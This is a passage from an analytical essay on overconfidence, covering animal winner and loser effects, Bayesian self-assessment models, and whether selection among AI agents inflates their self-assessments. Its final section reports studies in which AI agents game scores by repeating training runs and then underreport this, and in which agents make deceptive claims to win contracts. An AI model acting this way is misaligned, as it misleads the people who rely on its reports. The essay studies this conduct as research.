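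The survey also measured quick intuitions, and officials may do better when they analyse a question at length. Earlier studies of real intelligence work had mixed results. For instance, 1,514 forecasts by Canadian analysts of the Middle East were underconfident overall, while 199 American judgements about nuclear proliferation were overconfident at first but improved over time.

Some of the officials spent about two minutes reading about the overconfidence of earlier participants before they began. Their average squared error was 0.274, compared with 0.291 for the others, and nearly all of the improvement came from giving less extreme answers. Answering 50 per cent every time would have given an error of 0.25, so the warning removed less than half of the officials' excess error over that strategy. Friedman tested each official only once, so how long the improvement lasts is unknown.

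## Winner and loser effects in animals

In many species, an animal that has just won a fight is more likely to win its next one, even against a new opponent, and an animal that has just lost is more likely to lose again. Biologists call these the winner effect and the loser effect. A common explanation is that a fight changes an animal's estimate of its own strength. Researchers can't ask animals how likely they think they are to win, so they study how animals behave after a fight. Winning might make an animal overconfident, or the animal might be learning sensibly from the result.

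### Separating experience from strength

Strong animals would keep winning even if experience had no effect on later fights. Suppose that the stronger animal always wins and that opponents meet at random. An animal stronger than 80 per cent of the population then wins 80 per cent of its fights. Half of all animals win their first fight. Most of these winners are stronger than average, so as a group they win two thirds of their next fights.

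To rule this out, researchers randomly choose which animals will win. Smith and Dukas (2024), in *Winner and Loser Effects and Social Rank in Humans*, describe an experiment in which Bakker and colleagues let some male sticklebacks win by putting an intruder in their tank, and made others lose by putting them in another male's tank. Each fish then met an inexperienced opponent of its own size in a new tank. In these second contests, 65 per cent of the winners won again and all of the losers lost again.

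Staged fights between animals do not always end as researchers intend. Lerena, Antunes and Taborsky (2021), in *The interplay between winner–loser effects and social rank in cooperatively breeding vertebrates*, paired 18 cichlid fish with slightly smaller rivals to make them win and slightly larger ones to make them lose. An hour later, each fish competed for a shelter with an inexperienced fish of its own size. Winners won 16 of 24 contests and losers won 11 of 30. But 18 of the 72 first fights did not have the intended result, and the researchers left those fish out of the second contest. A fish that loses to a smaller rival is probably a poor fighter, so leaving it out makes the remaining winners look better. Using the same fish as winners and losers in different trials reduces this problem but does not remove it.

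### How large the effects are and how long they last

*Winner and loser effects* (Yan, Smith and colleagues, 2024), the largest recent review, combined 168 results from insects, arachnids, crustaceans, fishes, reptiles and mammals. Previous winners won about two thirds of their later fights, and previous losers lost about two thirds of theirs. Results did not differ significantly between studies that assigned wins at random and studies that let the animals sort themselves into winners and losers.

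Older reviews found a larger difference between the two effects. According to Lerena and colleagues, a 2006 review by Hsu, Earley and Wolf concluded that loser effects are generally stronger and last longer. They also report that a meta-analysis in *What sets the odds of winning and losing?* (Rutte, Taborsky and Brinkhof, 2006) found that a win nearly doubled an animal's chances in the next contest, while a defeat cut them more than fivefold. These figures probably refer to odds, since doubling a 50 per cent chance would make victory certain. If so, against an equal opponent, winners win almost 67 per cent of their next fights and losers less than 17 per cent. The newer figure for winners is about the same, but the one for losers is much less extreme. In *Bayesian updating for self-assessment explains social dominance and winner–loser effects* (2025), Perkes and Laskowski note that Yan and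 colleagues found wide variation between species but no general tendency for loser effects to be stronger.

Okada, Okada and colleagues write in *Loser-effect duration evolves independently of fighting ability* that the effects can last from ten minutes to ten days. In the broad-horned flour beetles they studied, the loser effect lasts about four days, during which fewer than a quarter of losers will fight. Winning has no effect on these beetles.

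### What an animal should learn from a fight

Suppose that an animal knows nothing about its chance of winning against a typical rival, and treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. Its best estimate is then 1/2. After w wins and l losses, Bayes's rule gives an estimate of

(w + 1)/(w + l + 2).

One win therefore raises the estimate to 2/3, and one loss lowers it to 1/3. If the estimate is m after n fights, a win raises it by (1 − m)/(n + 3), and a loss lowers it by m/(n + 3). The changes get smaller as the animal gains experience.

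| Record so far | Estimate | After another win | After another loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No fights** | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| **One win** | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| **One loss** | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| **Ten wins, ten losses** | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.48 |

In the earlier example, animals that had won their first fight won two thirds of their next fights. A winner that raises its estimate of its chance of winning to two thirds is therefore right on average, even though its first win may have been luck.

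This is no longer true when a researcher decides who wins. A randomly assigned win is not evidence of strength, so an animal that learns from it becomes too confident, and an assigned loser becomes too timid. The contestants in Schwardmann and van der Weele's experiment who drew a misleading ball were in the same position. The animal experiments show that animals respond to results, but the errors these experiments produce would not be typical in nature, where results are usually informative.

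A changed estimate alters behaviour only if it crosses the animal's decision threshold. If an animal fights whenever its estimate is above 0.4, novices and winners will fight and first-time losers will not. Researchers would then find a loser effect without a winner effect, as in the flour beetles.

### Why the effects should fade

In *Learning your own strength*, Fawcett and Johnstone (2010) predicted that winner and loser effects should change with age and experience. In their model, each animal is either strong or weak but does not know which, and repeatedly plays a version of the Hawk–Dove game. Their *Appendix A* gives the probability that an animal with any given record of wins and losses is strong.

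For example, suppose half of all animals are strong, and so are half of the rivals willing to fight. Two animals of equal strength are equally likely to win, and a weak animal beats a strong one 10 per cent of the time. Weak animals then win 30 per cent of their fights and strong ones 70 per cent, so each win multiplies an animal's odds of being strong by 7/3, and each loss multiplies them by 3/7. A novice that loses its first fight lowers its estimated chance of being strong from 50 to 30 per cent. An animal with 14 wins and 6 losses is 99.9 per cent sure that it is strong, and another loss lowers this only to 99.7 per cent.

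In this version, the effects fade for a different reason than in the table. An animal with ten wins and ten losses would still be unsure whether it was strong or weak, and its next win would affect it as much as a first win affects a novice. An experiment that gave animals equal numbers of wins and losses could distinguish the two versions.

Perkes and Laskowski note that young animals in Fawcett and Johnstone's model are very aggressive, because finding out early that they are strong is valuable. Suppose a victory is worth 10, a defeat is worth −12, and rivals always fight. A novice that estimates its chance of winning at 1/2 loses 1 on average by fighting once. But if it wins, its estimate rises to 2/3 and a second fight is worth 2.67 on average, while if it loses, it can avoid the second fight. The two opportunities together are worth −1 + 2.67/2, or about 0.33, so the novice should fight.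 An onlooker who considered only the first fight would think the novice overconfident.

In Fawcett and Johnstone's model, a strong animal that loses its first few fights by bad luck may keep retreating from rivals it could beat, because once it stops fighting it stops learning how strong it is. In Perkes and Laskowski's simulation, where animals can sometimes win with little effort, the unlucky ones usually recover.

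The experimental evidence on fading is limited. *Contest experience enhances aggressive behaviour in a fly* reports that male olive fruit flies that had won once fought harder than novices, and that a second win made little further difference. This fits the shrinking steps in the table, but losing also made the flies more aggressive, which does not fit. *Effects of age and experience on contest behavior in the burying beetle* reports that neither age nor social experience influenced the result of a male's second contest. The result of his first contest didn't influence it either, so there was no clear effect that could fade.

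*Prior contest experience exerts a long-term influence on subsequent winner and loser* reports on 480 contests between killifish, some of which had won or lost a fight a month earlier. A win or loss the day before the contest influenced these earlier losers more than the earlier winners. The number of past fights cannot explain this difference, because both groups had fought equally often, but a threshold could. In the table, earlier losers end up at 0.50 after a win and 0.25 after a second loss, while earlier winners end up at 0.75 after a second win and 0.50 after a loss. If the threshold were 0.4, the second result would change only the earlier losers' behaviour.

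Perkes and Laskowski suggest two tests of whether animals learn in a Bayesian way. If they do, experienced animals should respond less to a new result, and all animals should respond more to a surprising one, such as a win over a much larger rival. Simpler kinds of learning could also produce both patterns, so these results would not prove that animals learn this way, but their absence would be strong evidence against it.

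### Strategy and reinforcement

How an animal should respond to a defeat also depends on how its rivals behave. Mesterton-Gibbons (1999), in *On the evolution of pure winner and loser effects*, treated these effects as part of an evolutionarily stable strategy. In this model, an animal's assessment of its own strength depends on whether it is a novice, a winner or a loser. An animal that overestimates its strength gets into serious fights and loses them. Okada and colleagues explain that a loser effect should evolve alone when the harm from these losses is moderate and dominant animals have a large reproductive advantage. A winner effect should not evolve without a loser effect.

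The learning example suggests one reason for this. A threshold between 1/2 and 2/3 would make winners fight and all other animals retreat, but if novices never fought, there would be no winners. If novices fought to learn about their strength, they would already be as bold as winners, and only a defeat would change their behaviour.

Yet *Previous Experience and Contest Outcome* describes a parasitic wasp with a winner effect and no evident loser effect. The wasps fight over hosts for their eggs, and the proposed explanation is that winning makes a host seem more valuable. If so, the winners fight harder without believing they are any stronger.

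Leimar and Bshary (2022), in *Reproductive skew, fighting costs and winner–loser effects in social dominance evolution*, modelled groups of eight animals that learn by reinforcement and need no explicit estimate of their own strength. An animal becomes more likely to be aggressive when the results of aggression are better than expected, and less likely when they are worse. Part of what it learns applies only to the opponent it has just fought, and part carries over to other opponents. This carryover produces the winner and loser effects. Both the degree of carryover and how rewarding the animal finds aggression in itself can evolve.

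Leimar and Bshary found outcomes ranging from "stay-in" populations, with weak winner and loser effects, to "opt-out" populations, with strong ones. Strong effects were more common when animals could get much of their reproductive success without competing for rank. A low-ranking animal can then gain by giving up after a defeat and breeding without dominance. Such an animal is responding to the value of its alternatives and need not underestimate itself.

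### Belief, ability or the rival's response

A winner might also win again because rivals treat it differently. Rutte and colleagues call this the social-cue hypothesis. They contrast it with the self-assessment hypothesis, in which the animal learns about its own fighting ability. Crayfish provide some evidence for social cues. Bergman and Moore (2005) exposed crayfish for five days to the odours of other crayfish that had been made to win or lose fights. Those that smelled winners were less likely to start or win fights, and those that smelled losers were more likely to win.

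In an experiment with people, Smith and Dukas secretly matched players of a shooting game with a weak or a strong computer opponent, so that some won and others lost. The winners then did better than the losers against a standard computer opponent. Social cues cannot explain this difference, because the computer could not have responded to signs of a player's earlier result. Something in the players had changed, but it might have been their mood or effort rather than their opinion of their ability.

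Okada and colleagues tested whether the loser effect is tied to fighting ability by breeding beetles in which the effect was shorter. In each of three populations, they bred from 12 males that had lost a fight but won another four days later. After ten generations, about half of the males that lost a fight lost again four days later, compared with more than 80 per cent in the control populations. About 17 per cent of the variation in how long the effect lasted was heritable. Males with no fighting experience still won as often as those in the control populations and were no larger, so selection can change an animal's response to defeat without changing its fighting ability.

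A change in confidence alone may affect the result of a fight. In Perkes and Laskowski's simulation, animals try harder when they think they are likely to win. If two animals of equal size make efforts of 0.6 and 0.5, the one that tries harder wins about 65 per cent of the time, close to the average winner effect in Yan and colleagues' review. In Johnson and Fowler's model, by contrast, confidence does not help an agent win a fight.

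*Winner and loser effects are modulated by hormonal states* reports that killifish's levels of testosterone and a related hormone, 11-ketotestosterone, before a contest affected how they responded to winning or losing and how long the response lasted. Researchers know less about what happens in the brain, although Leimar and Bshary cite neuroscience research suggesting that animals learn dominance through processes similar to reinforcement learning.

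### Do animals overrate themselves?

Winner and loser effects do not show that animals overrate themselves on average. In the learning example, after each novice has had one fight, the half that won estimate their chance of winning at 2/3 and the half that lost estimate it at 1/3, so the average estimate is still 1/2.

Learning would also gradually remove an inborn bias. Suppose an animal's true chance of winning a fight is 1/2, but it starts life as though it had already won three fights, so it estimates its chance at 4/5. After ten wins and ten losses, its estimate is 14/25, or 0.56. A bias like the one in Johnson and Fowler's model could be permanent only if learning did not correct it in this way.

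Unlike Johnson and Fowler's agents, some animals may not compare themselves with their rivals. *Do lifetime contest costs affect the evolution of assessment strategies?* combines data on fights in 36 species. In species with costly fights, contests lasted longer when the loser was stronger, but the winner's strength did not affect their length. If losers had been judging their rivals, they should have given up sooner against strong ones. They seem to have fought until they reached their own limit, which requires no belief about who is stronger.

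If loser effects are stronger than winner effects, as the older reviews suggest, experience makes animals more cautious overall. With success rates of 67 per cent after a win and 17 per cent after a loss, experienced animals would win only 42 per cent of their fights against equally strong novices. Perhaps the novices were overconfident and defeat corrected them, but they may also have been fighting to learn about their strength. Inexperienced animals near the end of their lives could help distinguish these explanations, because they have little use for information about their strength. They should be cautious if their beliefs are accurate and bold if they are overconfident. In the burying beetles, age had no effect on whether a male won his first contest, but this does not show how willing the older males were to fight.

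## Would selection among AI agents favour inflated self-assessments?

Johnson and Fowler write that their model applies to "any replicating entity", and that overconfidence can also spread through imitation, learning, or trial and error. That could include large language models, which produce text and increasingly carry out tasks as agents. Developers and users select among these systems in at least three ways. During training, rewards strengthen whatever tendencies led to high-scoring answers. Developers then compare versions of a model and release the one that does best on tests. Users and firms choose which agents to use, and other developers copy the popular ones.

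An AI system's self-assessment here means the chance of success that it states, which researchers can compare with how often it succeeds.

No published simulation appears to have let AI agents' self-assessments evolve. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. Twenty agents used the same language model with different instructions, and each solved an arithmetic problem every round. Altered copies of profitable agents' instructions replaced those of agents that went bankrupt. When the market fined wrong answers, accuracy rose from 37 to 94 per cent over 25 rounds. When it charged only for the length of an agent's output, accuracy fell to 10 per cent, because agents that wrote less also made more mistakes. The agents did not know the rules and had no memory of earlier rounds.

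Selection can therefore change AI agents quickly, including in ways nobody intended. Whether it would inflate their self-assessments has to be inferred from what training, testing and customers reward.

### Tests that reward guessing

The clearest incentive comes from how developers score tests. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) found that nine of the ten popular tests it examined gave no credit for answering "I don't know". A typical test gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, so guessing can raise a score but never lower it.

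Suppose a model can answer 60 of 100 questions and has a one-in-four chance of guessing each of the others correctly. It scores 60 if it responds "I don't know" to the other 40, and 70 on average if it guesses. A developer who releases the higher-scoring version will release the one that guesses.

Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. If its chance of being right is p, answering then earns on average

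p − (1 − p)t/(1 − t),

which is positive only when p is above t. For a threshold of 0.75, the penalty is 3 points. (The paper gives it as 2, but the formula gives 3.) The model that guesses would now average 60 + 10 − 90 = −20.

A model can guess without being overconfident. If wrong answers carry no penalty, the best policy is to answer at any level of confidence, so a model should guess even when it knows it has only a 25 per cent chance of being right. It will score the same as a model that wrongly puts that chance at 90 per cent. An inflated self-assessment would raise the score only if the model followed a fixed rule, as Johnson and Fowler's agents do. For example, a model that never answered when its confidence was below 50 per cent would gain 10 points by overestimating its 25 per cent chances as 55 per cent.

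### Rewards for sounding sure

Many developers also train models on people's preferences. People compare pairs of answers, and a second model, called a reward model, learns to predict which answer they will prefer. Its scores then guide the training of the main model. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) cites evidence that people often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and that reward models inherit this preference. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) reports that every reward model tested was biased towards answers that stated high confidence, and that language models trained on human preferences were overconfident on five sets of questions.

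This resembles how confident people gain status, because in both cases the benefit comes from an audience. It rewards a model's stated confidence, whether or not the model acts on it.

Other rewards can produce the opposite bias. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) describes experiments with rewards that favoured either overconfidence or underconfidence. Each reward tended to produce the bias it favoured, which is good evidence that stated confidence depends on the training reward.

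Rewarding good calibration alone could encourage a model to give wrong answers on purpose. Suppose the model loses the squared difference between its stated confidence and the result, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. With a 60 per cent chance of being right, it does best to state 60 per cent, and loses 0.24 on average. But it would lose nothing by deliberately giving a wrong answer and stating zero confidence. Adding one point for every right answer removes this incentive, because the honest attempt then earns 0.36 on average and the deliberate mistake still earns nothing.

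### Do AI systems overestimate their chances?

Recent studies have mostly found that AI agents give inflated self-assessments. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (Prasad and Nguyen, 2025), ten models took part in 60 debates and privately stated their chance of winning after each of three speeches. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three models attempt 100 programming tasks, then asked another copy of each model how likely the finished work was to be correct. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to estimate its chances of resolving open conjectures in geometry, then had it try.

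| Model and task | Average stated chance | Actual success rate |
|---|---|---|
| **Ten models, after their first debate speech** | 73% | 50% |
| **GPT-5.2 Codex, programming** | 73% | 35% |
| **Gemini 3 Pro, programming** | 77% | 22% |
| **Claude Opus 4.5, programming** | 61% | 27% |
| **GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, 87 conjectures** | 62% | 10% |

The models in the debates gave probabilities of winning, which should average 50 per cent when one side must win, so Benoît and Dubra's objection about drivers does not apply. The average instead rose to 83 per cent by the last speech, even though the models had seen their opponents' arguments. In 62 per cent of the debates, both sides finally claimed at least a 75 per cent chance of winning.

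Models that debated copies of themselves initially put their chance of winning at 64 per cent. When Prasad and Nguyen told them that their chance was exactly 50 per cent, their estimates started at 50 per cent but still rose to 57. Human college debaters in an earlier study put their chances at 65 per cent on average, so the models were not unusually overconfident at the start.

Prasad and Nguyen mention Johnson and Fowler's theory as one possible explanation. But the models had not evolved by competing for resources, and their confidence did not seem to be aimed at rivals. When each model could see its opponent's estimated chance of winning, the opening estimates averaged 63.5 per cent, almost the same as when they were private.

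Kaddour and colleagues' results suggest that some of this overconfidence is a general tendency to overestimate success, rather than a bias towards the agent's own work. GPT-5.2 Codex and Gemini 3 Pro both overestimated the chance of success whoever had done the work. GPT rated its own work 23 percentage points higher than work by another company's model, but Gemini rated GPT's work 19 points higher than its own. The direction of the error also depended on when the researchers asked. Three quarters of the way through the tasks, Claude's average estimate was 17 per cent, which was too low.

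Asking the reviewing copy to look for bugs rather than to check that the work was correct reduced overconfidence by up to 15 points. For GPT-5.2 Codex, this lowered the estimates for good and bad work about equally, so the model became more cautious but no better at spotting failures.

Khaitan and colleagues also found a very large gap, but their method probably exaggerates it. They asked the model to list only problems it estimated it had at least a 50 per cent chance of solving. If its estimates contained large random errors, this would tend to select problems where the estimate was too high, even if the model had no general bias. The problems were also very hard, and people also tend to overestimate themselves on hard tasks.

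The model's estimates were still useful for choosing problems. It solved 4 of the 17 conjectures it had given at least a 75 per cent chance, compared with 5 of the other 70. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) likewise found that agents' stated confidence was too high to use as a probability but helped to rank tasks. A firm could benefit from using such estimates to decide what an agent should attempt first, despite the bias.

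### Overstated results

AI agents can also overstate what they have done without misjudging it. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI in which two models tried to invent a training method as good as a recent human one. The better attempt achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced better scores. One model's write-up mentioned this only in passing, and the other's left it out.

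In the transcripts, both models recognised that the repeated runs would inflate their scores. One described the runs as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the trained model that happened to score well. Owen and Bye are unsure how much of this was intentional cheating, confusion or incoherent behaviour, but the transcripts suggest that the models exaggerated their results rather than overestimating them.

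A simulation in *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026) shows how customers could encourage inflated claims. AI agents bid for contracts from a client, also an AI model, that saw their claims but not their true abilities. Each agent then used the result to revise its own instructions. When GPT-5 was told neither to deceive nor to be honest, its success rate rose from 6 to 48 per cent, and the share of its turns containing false claims rose from 64 to 78 per cent.

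These agents did not need to deceive themselves. Those that revised their strategies without guidance later identified all of their own deceptive statements. Some agents that the researchers had encouraged to deceive missed about 30 per cent of theirs. Ying and colleagues call this failure self-deception, but they also report that the agents reclassified deceptive tactics as necessary strategy. The agents may have known what was true and just stopped calling their claims deceptive.

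Other experiments suggest that competition has similar effects. *The Hunger Game Debate* (2025) found that models made more inflated claims about themselves when their instructions made the competition explicit. In *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), training models to win over simulated customers, voters or social media users increased undesirable behaviour in nine of ten cases. Neither result shows that the models came to overestimate themselves.

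### Contests that reward calibration

Forecasting contests create the opposite incentive, because entrants state probabilities for future events and the scoring penalises misplaced confidence. If developers chose among AI systems by their results in such contests, they would tend to favour calibrated ones. But a system could do well over many questions without judging its own abilities accurately, because the questions are about the world.

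Even a scoring rule that rewards honesty can favour overconfidence if only the top places count. Suppose many forecasters know that an event has a 70 per cent chance, and each scores 1 minus the squared error. Those who say 70 per cent score 0.79 on average, while one who says 100 per cent scores 0.70. But the overconfident forecaster beats the others whenever the event happens, which is 70 per cent of the time. If developers copied only the winner of a short contest, they would often copy an overconfident system, as in van Veelen and Nowak's roulette example. Over many questions, the accurate forecasters' higher average would usually put them ahead.

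### Do the conditions for overconfidence hold?

In Johnson and Fowler's model, overconfidence is advantageous because it corrects a fixed rule for claiming a prize. AI agents' rules seem to be more adjustable. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) offered language models a series of nine programming contracts that paid a dollar for success and cost a dollar for failure. Each model could complete about half of the tasks. The models' choices were roughly rational given their estimates of their chances of success, but those estimates were too high, so they accepted contracts they should have declined.

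After some failures, Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to accept only about half of the contracts, and its profits rose. Its estimated chance of success fell much less than its acceptance rate, so it had mainly become more cautious about acting on its estimates. GPT-4.1 hardly changed and made almost no profit. An accurate agent with a sensible threshold for accepting contracts would have done better than either, and overconfidence brought no advantage.

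Experience may not correct the bias permanently, though. An agent normally starts each conversation without memory of earlier ones, so it loses any caution it gained from experience unless its developer or user saves what it learned.

The effect of rivals and customers on selection is more speculative. A bias can change a rival's behaviour only if the rival can detect it and has a reason to respond. A firm could test a competitor's publicly available model thousands of times, so AI agents' biases may be easier to discover than people's. In negotiations or auctions, a reputation for overconfidence might then make other agents back down. But an agent that takes a test or writes a program alone has no rival to influence.

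Customers can make inflated claims unprofitable if they can check them easily. They can't rely on the agent's wording, since *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found that 75 per cent of language models' wrong answers contained no expression of doubt. But they can test a program by running it, and Khaitan and colleagues used proof-checking software to verify their model's solutions. Checking a research report, such as those in Epoch AI's test, takes much more work.

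Suppose an AI agent's inflated claim about itself earns its developer 10 if nobody checks it and loses the developer 40 if someone does. The claim is profitable on average if the chance of a check is below 10/(10 + 40), or 20 per cent. Since many customers use copies of the same model, exposing one claim could harm sales to other customers. If that raised the loss to 990, the claim would be profitable only if the chance of a check was below 1 per cent. Selection by customers should therefore favour inflated claims mainly in work such as research or long-term advice, where mistakes are hard to find or take years to appear.
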